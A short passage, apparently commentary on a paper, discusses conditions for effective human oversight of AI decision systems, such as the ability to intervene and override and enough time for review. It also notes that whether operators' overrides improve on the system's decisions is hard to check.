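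The paper also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit their role. The Supervisor adds practical measures such as stable working conditions, training and enough time for each review. An organisation could check most of this before it introduces an AI system, for example by timing how long a proper review takes and comparing that with each person's caseload.

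It would be harder to check whether the operators' judgement adds anything to the system's. A well-meaning bail judge with the defendant's file, full authority and plenty of time could meet all four conditions and still make overrides no better than random.
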